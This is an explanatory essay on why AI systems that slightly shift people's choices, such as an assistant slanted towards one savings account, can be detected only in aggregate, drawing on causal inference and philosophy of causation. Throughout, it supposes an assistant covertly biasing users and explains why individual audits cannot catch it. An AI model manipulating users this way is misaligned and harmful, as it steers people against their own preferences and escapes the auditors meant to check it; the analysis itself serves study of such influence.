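# Why probabilistic biasing of human choices by AI is detectable only in aggregate

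## What does it mean to shift a choice without forcing it?

Biasing a choice probabilistically means making a person more or less likely to pick an option while leaving the other options open. Shop layouts, default settings on forms and a friend's advice all do this, and so do many AI systems. A chat assistant can describe one product more warmly than another. A writing aid can suggest words that take a sentence in one direction. A recommender system, which picks the posts, videos or goods a person sees, can put some items at the top and others far down. The user can still buy the other product, delete the suggested words or scroll on.

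This kind of influence is hard to detect because a single choice looks the same whether or not something changed its odds. Researchers therefore look for it in groups of people, and to do that they need exact terms for what an influence does to a choice.

Suppose people use an assistant to choose between two savings accounts, A and B. When the assistant describes both accounts evenly, 50% of users pick A. The developer then changes the assistant to name A first and praise it a little more, and now 52% pick A. The probability of picking A without the influence is the baseline probability (p0, here 50%), and the probability with it is the shifted probability (p1, here 52%). The average effect is the difference between p1 and p0 across a population, here 2 percentage points. Among 1,000 users, 20 more people pick A, and 480 still pick B. Among ten million users, 200,000 more pick A, so a shift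 that no user would notice can be worth a lot of money to the bank that offers A.

### Forcing, biasing and the scale between them

Grim and Rescher (2023), in *Influence theory*, separate control from influence. Someone who controls an outcome can decide it at will, as a person using a light switch decides whether the light is on. "Mere influence" is the ability to change the probabilities of outcomes, and they think human efforts generally achieve no more than this. Parents influence their children's careers without controlling them. A chess player can rarely force a particular reply, but unless at least one player is playing very badly, each player's moves change the odds of the other's replies.

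Influence forces a choice when the outcome occurs whatever the person would otherwise have chosen. It biases a choice when it changes the probability of that choice but leaves the others possible, so what the person wants still makes a difference. To tell the two apart, one can ask whether the outcome would change if the person wanted something else. A commenter on *knowledge manipulation and free will*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of asking an AI for help with buying shoes. If the buyer ends up with blue shoes no matter which shoes he liked to begin with, something has gone wrong between his preferences and his purchase. Another LessWrong post, *information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, proposes building the same test into training. Developers would reward an AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, and would train it across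 many different things that people might have wanted.

Suppose that before opening the assistant, 40% of users lean towards A, 40% lean towards B, and 20% lean towards neither.

| Users' own leaning | Share of users | Pick A with the even assistant | Pick A with the biasing assistant | Pick A with a forcing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A | 40% | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| None | 20% | 50% | 56% | 100% |
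| Towards B | 40% | 10% | 11% | 100% |
| All users | 100% | 50% | 52% | 100% |

With the biasing assistant, the choice still depends mostly on the user's own leaning. People who lean towards A pick it about eight times as often as people who lean towards B. A forcing assistant would open account A whatever the user typed. The rows would then be identical, and no one could tell from the outcomes alone what users wanted.

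The biasing and forcing assistants differ only in degree. Suppose the share of B-leaning users moved away from B rose from 11% to 50%, then to 90%, then to 99%. One in a hundred of them would still get the account she wanted, so the assistant would still meet the definition of biasing, even though for most practical purposes it would be forcing the choice.

Ethicists draw similar scales. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), described a spectrum from compulsion through coercion and manipulation to persuasion and simple requests. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, uses a continuum from fully controlling to fully noncontrolling influence. He examines nudges, which make an action more likely through quick, shallow thinking, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. For Saghai, a nudge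 preserves a person's freedom of choice if it removes none of her options and she can easily refrain from the action when she does not want to do it. To refrain easily, she must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the impulse it triggers, and nothing in her circumstances can make either hard.

Saghai's scale measures how hard an influence is to resist, and an influence that is easy to resist can still change many people's choices. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) mention organ donor forms in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. When a government makes registration the default, registrations rise greatly because people tend to leave defaults alone, yet a person who objects need only opt out. A large average effect therefore does not by itself put an influence near the forcing end of the scale. To place it there, one would have to know what happened to the people who firmly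 wanted something else.

Saghai's test is whether a person could easily refrain if she did not want the thing. He accepts that it does not apply to people who have no preference until the influence gives them one. In the invented table, these are the users with no leaning, and their choices shift the most.

### Two possible choices for each person

The table describes groups. To describe the assistant's effect on one user, statisticians define two potential outcomes. Y1 is the choice she would make with the slanted assistant, and Y0 is the choice she would make with the even one. Each equals 1 if she picks A and 0 if she picks B. The effect of the slant on her is Y1 − Y0, so it can be 1, 0 or −1. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, starts with individual effects like this one and builds average effects from them. UC Davis' course notes, *A Definition of Causal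 Effect*, follow the book and give the example of Zeus, who would die if he received a heart transplant and survive if he did not, so the transplant has a causal effect on him.

Only one of the two outcomes happens. The other is the counterfactual, what the same person would have chosen had the AI system behaved differently. The textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* describes a counterfactual as an alternative history that exists only as a thought experiment. Because nobody can observe it, nobody can calculate the difference between the two outcomes for any individual.

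In this notation, p1 is the average of Y1 over the whole population, which is the share who would pick A if everyone had the slanted assistant. The average of Y0 is p0, the share who would pick A if everyone had the even one. Both averages are partly hypothetical, because each user can have only one assistant at the moment of choice, but an experimenter can estimate them by random assignment. The experimenter flips a coin for each user and assigns the slanted assistant on heads and the even one on tails. The users who get tails are the comparison group. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on anyone's income, mood or fondness for account A, the two groups contain the same mix of people, apart from chance differences. The share who pick A in the first group therefore estimates p1 for the whole population, and the share in the comparison group estimates p0.

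This comparison would be unreliable if users picked their own assistant. If people who already liked account A were drawn to the assistant that praised it, that assistant's users would pick A more often even if the praise had no effect.

Lecture notes that are also titled *Causal Inference* set out three conditions under which the group averages stand in for p1 and p0:

- Consistency: the choice that a user makes with the slanted assistant is her Y1, and the choice that she makes with the even one is her Y0.
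- Randomization: which assistant she gets has nothing to do with her potential outcomes.
- Non-interference: the assistant that one user gets does not affect what another user chooses.

Assigning people by coin flip ensures that the second condition holds. The third can fail even in a careful experiment, for instance when friends discuss their savings, or when a recommender system changes what some people post and others read those posts.

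The baseline "without the influence" also has to specify what the system would have done instead. For the savings assistant, the alternative is an even description of both accounts. For a recommender system, the alternative is much less obvious, and Carroll and colleagues list several candidates: random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's system, or no platform at all. Each candidate gives its own p0, and so its own average effect.

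The table gave users probabilities, while Y1 and Y0 are definite choices, but the two descriptions are consistent. A user with no leaning may choose differently depending on her mood or what she read that morning. If all such factors are fixed, each assistant leads her to one choice. If they vary from day to day, she has a 50% chance of picking A with one assistant and a 56% chance with the other. The averages p0 and p1 are the same under either description.

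### The four kinds of people behind one number

With two assistants and two accounts, a person can respond in only four ways. Some people pick A with either assistant, and some pick B with either. Some pick B with the even assistant, but the slanted one moves them to A. Others pick A with the even assistant but B with the slanted one, because the extra praise for A makes them suspicious.

With the slanted assistant, the people who pick A are those who always pick it and those whom the slant moves towards it. With the even assistant, they are those who always pick A and those whom the slant would have driven away. In symbols:

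p1 = always A + moved towards A

p0 = always A + moved away from A

p1 − p0 = moved towards A − moved away from A

The people who always pick A drop out of the subtraction, and those who never pick it were not in either line. So the 2-point effect is the difference between the last two groups, and very different populations can produce it. Here are two, with 1,000 users each:

| Type of user | First population | Second population |
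|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 500 | 400 |
| Never picks A | 480 | 380 |
| Moved towards A | 20 | 120 |
| Moved away from A | 0 | 100 |
| Picks of A with the even assistant | 500 | 500 |
| Picks of A with the slanted assistant | 520 | 520 |

In the first population the slant changes 20 people's choices. In the second it changes 220, and the average effect is still 2 points.

The effects on the two groups can also cancel out entirely. In the UC Davis notes, 10 of the 20 members of Zeus's family would die if everyone had the transplant, and 10 would die if nobody did, so the average effect is zero. Since the transplant kills Zeus, it must save at least one of his relatives for the totals to be equal.

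The slant can move a person towards A without forcing her. Suppose she picks A with the slanted assistant but would have picked B with the even one. She may have preferred B only slightly. If she had cared more, she might have kept to B, whereas forcing would have led her to A however much she cared.

### Why a shift is not yet a wrong

Honest advice changes probabilities too. Suppose account B charges a fee that most people overlook, and the assistant starts to mention it. The share of people who pick account A may well rise from 50% to 52%. If the assistant had invented the fee, the share may have risen by the same amount. An experiment that recorded only which account people picked could not then distinguish the honest warning from the lie.

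The word "manipulation" is meant to mark off the bad cases, but philosophers disagree about what it covers. They usually contrast it with both rational persuasion and coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some define it as influence that bypasses a person's reason, some as trickery and some as pressure, while others doubt that any definition will fit all the cases. Most philosophers also deny that manipulation is always wrong on balance. The standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden.

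True statements do not settle the question either. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when a surgeon tells them that 90% survive than when she tells them that 10% die. Both sentences are true, and she has to choose some wording, just as an assistant has to name one of the two accounts first. But the need to choose does not seem to make it harmless to pick the wording on purpose, as some defenders of nudges conclude it does. Passengers on a packed train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not make it acceptable to push someone out of the door deliberately.

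Carroll and colleagues find that notions of manipulation by AI systems depend on four factors: incentives (whether training rewarded the system for changing people), intent (whether the system acts as though it were planning to change them), covertness (whether the people are unaware of it) and harm (whether it leaves them worse off). None of these can be determined from p1 − p0. Carroll and colleagues also note that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that some systems exist for that purpose. For example, a tutoring program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is useful only if it changes the pupil's beliefs about maths.

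We also can't tell from the size of a shift whether people were helped to do what they wanted or steered away from it. Saghai discusses a policy that gives American Medicare patients the generic version of a drug unless they ask for the brand name. The policy works against patients who would have taken the brand for no good reason and helps those who wanted the cheaper drug but did not know its name, yet both groups add to the same average effect.

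The post *knowledge manipulation and free will* imagines that what Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, ate for breakfast in 1983 affected his decision not to pass on a warning of incoming missiles. An AI that served him eggs in order to get that decision would have manipulated him, but one that served them without knowing their effect would not have, even though the eggs affected him in the same way. The post suggests that an AI should know how its actions affect people's decisions but ignore that influence when choosing an action. A commenter objects that the AI could take the influence into account and be open about it, so that Petrov could resist it if he wished.

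A test for manipulation that measured only the average effect would also miss failed attempts. An assistant that lied to every user about account B but convinced none of them would have an average effect of zero.

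## Why can one choice not show that its odds were changed?

An auditor wants to know whether a particular user of the savings assistant got the slanted version. He knows that the developer gave that version to half of all users at random, and that it raises the share who pick account A from 50% to 52%. He can see only that this user picked A.

One user's choice of A is very weak evidence that her assistant is slanted towards A. She picks A with a probability of 52% if the assistant is slanted and 50% if it is even. Dividing 52% by 50% gives a likelihood ratio of 1.04, which measures how strongly her choice favours the first hypothesis over the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that her choice gave no information about which assistant she had.

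The auditor multiplies his starting odds by this ratio. He started at 1 to 1, because half of all users had the slanted assistant, so he ends at 1.04 to 1. That is a probability of 1.04 / 2.04, or about 51%, that she had the slanted assistant. If she had picked B, the ratio would have been 48 / 50 = 0.96, and he would have ended at about 49%. He learns almost nothing from either choice. If he had believed that only one user in a hundred had the slanted assistant, seeing A would have raised the probability from 1% to 1.04%.

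### The most that any test could achieve

A cleverer way of interpreting the choice would not help the auditor much. Suppose he adopts a rule for when to raise an alarm, based on what a user picked. The rule's false-alarm rate is how often he would raise an alarm about users who had the even assistant, and its power is how often he would raise one about users who had the slanted assistant. He wants high power and a low false-alarm rate.

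How far apart the two can be depends on the total variation distance between the hypotheses, which is the largest difference in any one event's probability under the two hypotheses. With two accounts, the only events that matter are "she picks A" (52% against 50%) and "she picks B" (48% against 50%). Both differ by 2 percentage points, so the distance is 0.02.

To see why this limits every rule, let *a* be the probability that the rule raises an alarm after a pick of A, and *b* the probability that it does so after a pick of B. A rule that always reacts to A and never to B has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and a rule that sometimes tosses a coin has values in between. Then:

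false-alarm rate = 0.50*a* + 0.50*b*

power = 0.52*a* + 0.48*b*

power − false-alarm rate = 0.02 × (*a* − *b*)

Since *a* and *b* are probabilities, *a* − *b* is at most 1, so the power of any rule that uses only the choice can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 2 percentage points. An auditor who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% will catch at most 7% of the users who had the slanted assistant.

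He can't even reach 7%. To gain the full 2 points, he would have to raise an alarm at every pick of A, which would cause a false alarm for half of the users with the even assistant. To keep false alarms down to 5%, he can raise an alarm at only one in ten picks of A, which gives him a power of 5.2%, compared with 5% if he ignored the choices and raised alarms at random.

Knowing what the user wanted beforehand would help a little. In the previous section's invented table, the slant had its largest effect on users with no leaning, who went from 50% to 56%. For them the distance is 0.06, and the best rule with a 5% false-alarm rate has a power of 5.6%.

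The same inequality limits the software universities use to judge whether a student or an AI system wrote an essay. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies it to a detector that is given only one text. Suppose the student who writes most like the AI system is at a distance of 0.05 from it, and the university wants no student to face a false-alarm rate above 1%. The detector can then catch at most 6% of the AI-written essays. Garland describes the mathematics as standard. The paper adds that better software cannot remove the limit, because the assessor does not know how each student normally writes.

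An essay still gives a detector far more evidence than a choice between two accounts. Garland cites 2023 estimates by Sadasivan and colleagues that put the distance between human and AI text at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for passages of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), though these were for GPT-3 models and the distance shrinks as models improve. Garland recommends that universities collect more from each student, such as drafts, oral exams and earlier writing. The auditor of the savings assistant could also collect more evidence, for instance by reading the conversation, since the limit of 2 points applies only when he has nothing but the choice.

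### A forced choice can be just as hard to spot

Even forcing is often not obvious in a single case. Suppose the assistant opens account A whatever the user types. A user of this assistant gets A 100% of the time, compared with 50% for a user of the even assistant. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so seeing A raises an auditor's probability that the choice was forced from 50% to only 67%. If the auditor accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, he will catch one forced user in ten.

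Suppose A is an obscure account that only one user in a thousand picks with the even assistant. If the assistant forces A on someone, the ratio is 100% / 0.1% = 1,000, and the auditor's confidence that the choice was forced rises from 50% to 99.9%. This case differs from the previous one only in how often users pick A with the even assistant.

| Influence | Baseline (p0) | Shifted (p1) | Likelihood ratio of seeing A | An even prior moves to |
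|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasing, common choice | 50% | 52% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Forcing, common choice | 50% | 100% | 2 | 67% |
| Biasing, rare choice | 0.1% | 2.1% | 21 | 95% |
| Forcing, rare choice | 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The third row fits poorly with the idea that biasing is detectable only in aggregate. Its average effect is the same as the first row's, 2 percentage points, but one pick of the obscure account is stronger evidence of biasing than one pick of a popular account is of forcing. So how easy it is to detect an influence in a single case depends on the baseline as well as the influence's strength. The idea works best for choices that many people would make anyway, which are usually the ones a seller would want to bias.

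Even when the assistant favors a rare choice, evidence of the bias seldom appears. With the biasing assistant, 97.9% of users still don't pick the obscure account, and the auditor learns almost nothing from their choices. If he raised an alarm every time someone picked it, his false-alarm rate would be just 0.1%, but his power would be only 2.1%.

He also needs to know that the baseline is 0.1%, and he can't learn that from the user's one choice. He has to have seen what many other people choose, or what she chose on many other occasions. If she had been asking her friends about the obscure account for weeks, her own baseline might be close to 100%, and her pick would then be almost no evidence that the AI changed her odds. So most of the evidence in a striking single case comes from comparing it with other cases.

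An auditor who searches for unusual choices will find them whether or not anyone has interfered. Among ten million users of the even assistant, about 10,000 pick the obscure account of their own accord. And if the auditor initially thought that only one user in a thousand was being forced, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability that this user was forced to only about 50%.

A single choice can rule out forcing but not biasing. If a user picks B, the assistant cannot have been forcing A on her, but it may still have been biasing her toward A, because biasing leaves the other options open.

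### The choice that nobody sees

Suppose the auditor learns from the developer's logs that the user had the slanted assistant. He still doesn't know whether the slant changed what she chose.

He has seen Y1, her choice with the slanted assistant, but not Y0, her choice with the even one. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Holland's example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. She has one test score at the end, and nobody will ever see the score she would have got on the standard programme.

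Holland points out that when someone flicks a switch and the light comes on, their confidence that it would otherwise have stayed off depends on assuming that the light behaves the same way from one moment to the next. If the light had been flickering for no apparent reason beforehand, they could no longer be sure that the switch had turned it on. Similarly, if a user picks A half the time anyway, a single choice of A doesn't show that the AI influenced it.

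Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things stay the same. A scientist who has studied laboratory equipment carefully may believe that, if nothing were changed, it would give the same reading today as it did last week. The scientist can then make a change and compare today's reading with last week's. The belief can't be proved, but with good equipment the assumption may be safe.

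The auditor could let the user choose with the even assistant first and with the slanted one a week later. He would have to assume that her choice with the even assistant would have been the same on any day, and that making it did not affect her later choice. With people, these assumptions are usually poor. She might remember her earlier answer and want to be consistent, or she might have read something about the bank in the meantime.

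The other way, and the usual one, is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on an individual. But the average effect doesn't determine how likely it is that a given user's choice was changed. In the two invented populations of the previous section, the average effect was the same, yet of the 520 users who picked A, 20 would otherwise have picked B in one population and 120 in the other. The chance that a given user who picked A would otherwise have picked B is called the probability of necessity, and her own choice doesn't show which population she comes from.

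### Is there a fact about what she would have done?

Holland's problem concerns what people can observe. There may still be a definite answer to what the user would have picked, even though no one can observe it. Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that such an answer exists.

Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, explains the disagreement with a card game. In the standard model, nature deals each person one face-down card for each treatment. The card for the even assistant has "A" or "B" printed on it, whichever the person would pick with that assistant. The auditor can turn over only one of her cards, but the other also has a choice printed on it. This assumes a principle philosophers call Conditional Excluded Middle, which says that either she would have picked A with that assistant or she would not have.

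Lin then replaces each card with a shuffled deck. A user with no leaning might have 50 "A" cards in every hundred in the even assistant's deck and 56 in every hundred in the slanted assistant's deck. When she uses an assistant, she draws a card from the matching deck. The effect of the slant on her is now the difference between the decks, 6 percentage points. If she draws "A" from the slanted deck, there is no particular card that she would have drawn from the other deck, because she could have drawn either "A" or "B".

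The philosopher David Lewis took this second view of chancy events. In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, he imagines an event that happens after its cause gave it an 88% chance, and that would have had a 3% chance without the cause. An objector says that the cause probably made the difference, but that there is a 3% probability the event would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which kind of case this is. Lewis replies that the objector assumes there are two kinds of case.

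Lewis argues by elimination. If it were true that the event would have happened anyway, something about the world would have to make it true. The laws of nature and earlier events can't, because by hypothesis they leave the event to chance. Later events can't either, since we don't normally hold them fixed when we imagine how things might have gone differently. That leaves some extra hidden feature of the world, and he thinks intuition alone is not a good enough reason to believe in one.

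Sometimes what looks like chance is the result of details too small for anyone to discover in advance. Lewis calls this counterfeit chance, and he concedes to the objector that in such cases there is a hidden fact about what would have happened. If people's choices depend in this way on their mood, their memories and what they had for lunch, then there is a fact about which option, A or B, the user would have picked with the even assistant, and the objector is right about her.

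Lewis still held that chancy events can have causes. On his account, one event depends causally on another if its chance would have been lower by a large factor without the other. Drops from 100% to 10% and from 1% to 0.1% both qualify. So if someone wires a bomb to a randomiser and the bomb goes off, she caused the explosion, however low she set the odds, because an explosion would have been far less likely without her.

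The slant on the savings assistant fails this condition. Without it, the chance of picking A would have been 50% instead of 52%, a factor of 1.04. The auditor's likelihood ratio is also 1.04, because both are p1 divided by p0. So on Lewis's theory, the choices that depend directly on a slant tend to be the ones that are good evidence of it. The obscure account, with its factor of 21, would probably meet the condition.

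Lewis also allows causes to work through a chain of steps, which complicates the case of the common choice. Suppose the assistant's praise led the user to think "A is the safe one", which she would almost certainly not have thought otherwise, and that this thought made her far more likely to pick A. Each step then meets Lewis's condition, so the slant caused her choice even though it barely moves the average. In one of Lewis's own cases, a cause even makes its effect less likely overall, because someone switches off a reliable machine and switches on an unreliable one, which happens to work. Showing that such a chain led to this user's choice would require knowing what went on in her mind, which "she picked A" does not reveal.

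Other theories of causation require less. Hitchcock describes perhaps the simplest probabilistic theory, in which a cause is anything that raises the probability of its effect. By that standard, a 2-point slant is a cause of the choice. Much of the disagreement over whether the assistant "caused" her to pick A would then be about what the word means, since both sides could accept the same two probabilities.

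The statistician Philip Dawid asks how anyone could check a counterfactual, which is a different question from Lewis's about what the world would have to contain for one to be true. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he objects that researchers can never observe counterfactual outcomes or test their assumptions about them, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. For example, an experiment would give the same result in both of the invented populations, so an analyst who says that 20 people changed their choice, and not 120, is relying on something other than the data.

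Dawid separates two kinds of question. A person with a headache may ask whether aspirin will help, and a person whose headache has gone may ask whether it went because of the aspirin. For the savings assistant, the questions are whether the slant will make users more likely to pick A, and whether this user picked A because of it. Dawid thinks researchers can answer the first kind, about the effects of a cause, without counterfactuals, by comparing the probabilities of the outcomes under each action. They do need counterfactuals for the second kind, which traces an observed effect back to its cause, and he warns that they can rarely expect a clear answer unless the process is close to deterministic. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) quotes John Stuart Mill, who had noticed by 1843 that effects of causes are in general much easier to study than causes of effects.

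On Dawid's view, then, the auditor can report that the slant adds 2 points. If he also says that it changed this user's mind, he should list the assumptions he needed and tell readers that he cannot test some of them. This does not amount to calling the claim meaningless. Dawid and two colleagues later wrote in *The Probability of Causation* (2017) that there is currently no alternative to potential outcomes for questions of this kind.

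The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks Dawid rejects too much when he calls it fatalistic to suppose that each person has a fixed response to each treatment. In a published comment, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) agrees that this sounds fatalistic if the response depends on the person alone. But he takes it to depend also on all the biological and psychological circumstances of the moment. In his view, the person and these circumstances together determine the outcome, and what we call chance is our ignorance of these details. This is Lewis's counterfeit chance, which Pearl regards as a perfectly good model of everything above the quantum scale.

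Pearl also argues that claims about individuals can be tested. If aspirin cured someone's last headache, it should be more likely than average to help with her next one, and researchers can check this by following people through many headaches. The auditor could similarly give the same user a long series of financial choices, switching the slant on at random, and see how often she goes along with it.

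This would be worth doing, but it would not settle what she would have done on the first occasion. Suppose one user's choices are truly random, at 50% and 56%, and another's depend entirely on a mood that changes from day to day and happens to produce the same percentages. Their records would look alike because, as Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) note in *Russian roulette*, one can rewrite any model with random outcomes as a mixture of models with definite ones. A long series of choices can therefore show the auditor her percentages, but not whether the outcome on any one occasion was already fixed.

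The argument has continued since. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls a proposal by Pearl and others for choosing individual patients' treatments "dangerously misguided". *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) reports that some recent mathematical models of causation no longer require every counterfactual question to have exactly one answer.

Whether each person has a card or a deck makes little difference when estimating an average effect. Lin shows that a standard method of estimating effects from experiments gives the same number either way, and that only the interpretation changes. The distinction matters much more for deciding who was influenced. If each user has a card, the slant changed only a few people's choices, and a regulator who wanted to compensate the people it moved would be looking for those few. If each user has a deck, the slant raised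 the chance of picking A by 6 points for every user with no leaning, including those who went on to pick B.

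## Can group results or conversation records prove that one person was influenced?

Suppose a user opened account A, regretted it and now wants compensation because she thinks the slanted assistant changed her mind. Everyone accepts that she had the slanted version and that the slant raises the share of users who pick A from 50% to 52%, as the developer found by testing it on millions of users. Her claim depends on the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that a user who picked A with the slanted assistant (Y1 = 1) would have picked B with the even one (Y0 = 0).

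### What an experiment implies about one user

Group results can't give this probability exactly, but they set upper and lower limits on it. Tian and Pearl (2000) derived these limits in *Probabilities of Causation*, and we can see where they come from by counting 1,000 users.

Let x be the number of users whom the slant moves towards A. With the slanted assistant, 520 users pick A, so the other 520 − x always pick it. With the even assistant, 500 users pick A, made up of the 520 − x who always do and x − 20 whom the slant would drive away. That leaves 500 − x who never pick A.

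| Type of user | Number in 1,000 | If x is as low as possible | If x is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards A | x | 20 | 500 |
| Always picks A | 520 − x | 500 | 20 |
| Moved away from A | x − 20 | 0 | 480 |
| Never picks A | 500 − x | 480 | 0 |

No group can have fewer than zero people in it, so x is at least 20 and at most 500. Of the 520 users who pick A with the slanted assistant, x would otherwise have picked B. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 20 / 520, or about 4%, and at most 500 / 520, or about 96%. In general:

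at least (p1 − p0) / p1, or zero if that is negative

at most (1 − p0) / p1, or one if that is larger

If the slant moves x users towards A and x − 20 away from it, it changes x + (x − 20) users' choices in all, which can be anything from 20 to 980. So a 2-point effect in an experiment is consistent with a slant that changed 2% of people's choices and with one that changed 98% of them. Nobody would believe that praise for A turned almost every user away from the option she would otherwise have chosen. But the experiment would have had the same result if it had, so anyone who rejects that explanation is relying on what they know about people.

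A larger experiment wouldn't narrow the range. The calculation already treats 50% and 52% as exact, and a larger sample could only make those percentages more precise. With a small sample, the auditor would have to add his uncertainty about them. The range exists because he sees each user choose with only one of the two assistants, however many users he adds. Tian and Pearl show that the limits are sharp, meaning that no other analysis of the same experiment can narrow them without further assumptions. The limits also assume that each user has a definite choice with each assistant, which Lewis would deny if choices are truly random.

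The probability of necessity depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 1% of users pick a less popular account with the even assistant and 3% pick it with a slanted one, so the average effect is still 2 points. Of the 30 users in 1,000 who pick it with the slanted assistant, at most 10 would have picked it anyway, because only 10 in 1,000 pick it with the even one. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 20 / 30, or 67%, and could be 100%.

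| Influence | p0 | p1 | Probability of necessity | Share of people whose choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasing, common choice | 50% | 52% | 4% to 96% | 2% to 98% |
| Biasing, uncommon choice | 1% | 3% | 67% to 100% | 2% to 4% |
| Biasing, rare choice | 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% to 100% | 2% to 2.2% |
| Forcing, common choice | 50% | 100% | exactly 50% | exactly 50% |

In the last row, the range narrows to a single number, 50%. The assistant forces everyone into A, so nobody ends up with B, and the assistant can't have driven anyone away from A. Half of its users would have chosen A anyway. Even a user who could prove that her assistant forced A on her would therefore have only a 50% chance of being someone whose choice it changed.

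### What narrows the range

The quickest way to narrow the range is to assume that the slant drives nobody away from A, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. Then x − 20 is zero, so x is exactly 20, and the probability of necessity is 4% for the savings account and 67% for the account that goes from 1% to 3%. Both figures are the lowest in their ranges, so a developer defending against the claim would want the court to accept monotonicity.

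The assumption can make a large difference with real data too. In *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024) analysed records from an American job training programme. They estimated how likely it was that a trainee who went on to have a high income, defined as more than $2,650, would have earned less without the training. The probability was between 17% and 88% without monotonicity, and 17% if they assumed monotonicity, meaning that the training lowered nobody's income.

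Zhang and colleagues point out that data can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. If the slant lowered the share of pensioners who pick A, it must have driven some pensioners away from A. But if it raised the share in every group the auditor checked, it could still have driven some people in each group away from A while drawing more people to it.

Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, call monotonicity restrictive where people differ a lot from one another. They study outcomes that vary along a scale, such as blood pressure, and suggest, among other options, assuming only that a person's two potential outcomes tend to go together. Applied to the savings accounts, this would mean that users who pick A with the slanted assistant are at least as likely as the average user to pick it with the even one. Since the average user picks A with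 the even assistant half the time, at least half of the users who picked A with the slanted one would have picked it anyway, and the probability of necessity would be between 4% and 50%. This assumption seems reasonable for savings accounts and roughly halves the range, but the experiment can't confirm it either.

Knowing more about the user helps without any assumption of this kind. In the first section's invented table, the slant's effect depended on which account users leaned towards before they opened the assistant. The same formulas can be applied to each group separately:

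| User's own leaning | p0 | p1 | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A | 90% | 91% | 1% to 11% |
| None | 50% | 56% | 11% to 89% |
| Towards B | 10% | 11% | 9% to 100% |

If the user claiming compensation already leaned towards A, the assistant very probably made no difference to her. If she leaned towards B, the experiment provides almost no evidence about her case.

Recording other people's leanings helps even if nobody knows which way she leaned. At most 10% of the A-leaning users and 50% of the users with no leaning can have moved towards A, since only those shares pick B with the even assistant. At most 11% of the B-leaning users can have moved, since only 11% of them pick A with the slanted assistant. Together that makes at most 184 users in 1,000, and 184 / 520 is 35%. Asking people one question has lowered the upper limit from 96% to 35%. The auditor has to ask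 it before the conversation begins, since the slant could change the answer.

Personal characteristics can also raise the lower limit if the influence has opposite effects on different groups. *The Probability of Causation* gives an example in which half of all patients have some trait. The treatment raises recovery from 12% to 60% among patients with the trait and lowers it from 24% to 12% among the rest. Overall, recovery rises from 18% to 36%. Based on the overall rates alone, the probability of necessity for a patient who took the treatment and recovered is at least 50%. Using the rates for each group, it is at least 80% if she is known to have the trait and at least 67% if nobody knows, because a patient who recovered after treatment is more likely to have the trait.

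Another source of information is what happened to people who chose for themselves whether to have the treatment. Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, imagine an experiment in which 30% of people die if they take a drug and 12% die if they don't. Outside the experiment, 100 people choose to take the drug and 18 die, while 100 similar people choose not to and 24 die. The experiment implies that if none of these 200 people had taken the drug, 12% of them, or 24 people, would have died. The group that refused it already accounts for all 24. So none of the 18 who took it and died would have died without it, even though the lower death rate among those who took the drug makes it look safe. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%, whereas the experiment alone gave a range of 60% to 100%.

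The auditor of the savings assistant could try the same thing if some users had chosen to turn on the slanted version. He would have to assume that the people in the experiment resembled those users, and the result would rarely be as neat as in a constructed example.

### Following the influence step by step

A lawyer for the user might try to show how the slant influenced her: the assistant praised A, she read the praise, she came to think of A as the safe account, and so she picked it. Confirming each step usually makes the conclusion more certain, but by less than one might expect.

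In the drug example, suppose the drug kills people only by causing a certain reaction. The reaction occurs in 25% of people who take the drug and 2.5% of people who don't, and 90% of people with the reaction die, compared with 10% of people without it. If the court knows these figures but not whether the patient had the reaction, the range shrinks from 60–100% to 60–76%. The lower limit, which is the one the patient's family needs, stays at 60%.

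Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, consider how observing the intermediate steps in an individual case affects what we can conclude about its cause. In their example, a medicine raises the share of children in good health from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy, so the probability that the medicine caused her good health is between 50% and 100%. Suppose researchers know of a long chain of equally strong steps between the medicine and good health, and have checked every step in Ann's case with favorable results. Even with an unlimited number of steps, the range might only narrow to 58–100%.

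Chains whose steps differ in strength can raise the lower limit on the probability of causation. Suppose a prescription is the only way to get the medicine, the medicine cures anyone who would otherwise be sick, and Ann is known to have taken it. The probability that the prescription caused her recovery is then exactly two thirds, because one child in three would have been healthy anyway. For the same overall effect, no evidence about any chain could raise the lower limit above two thirds.

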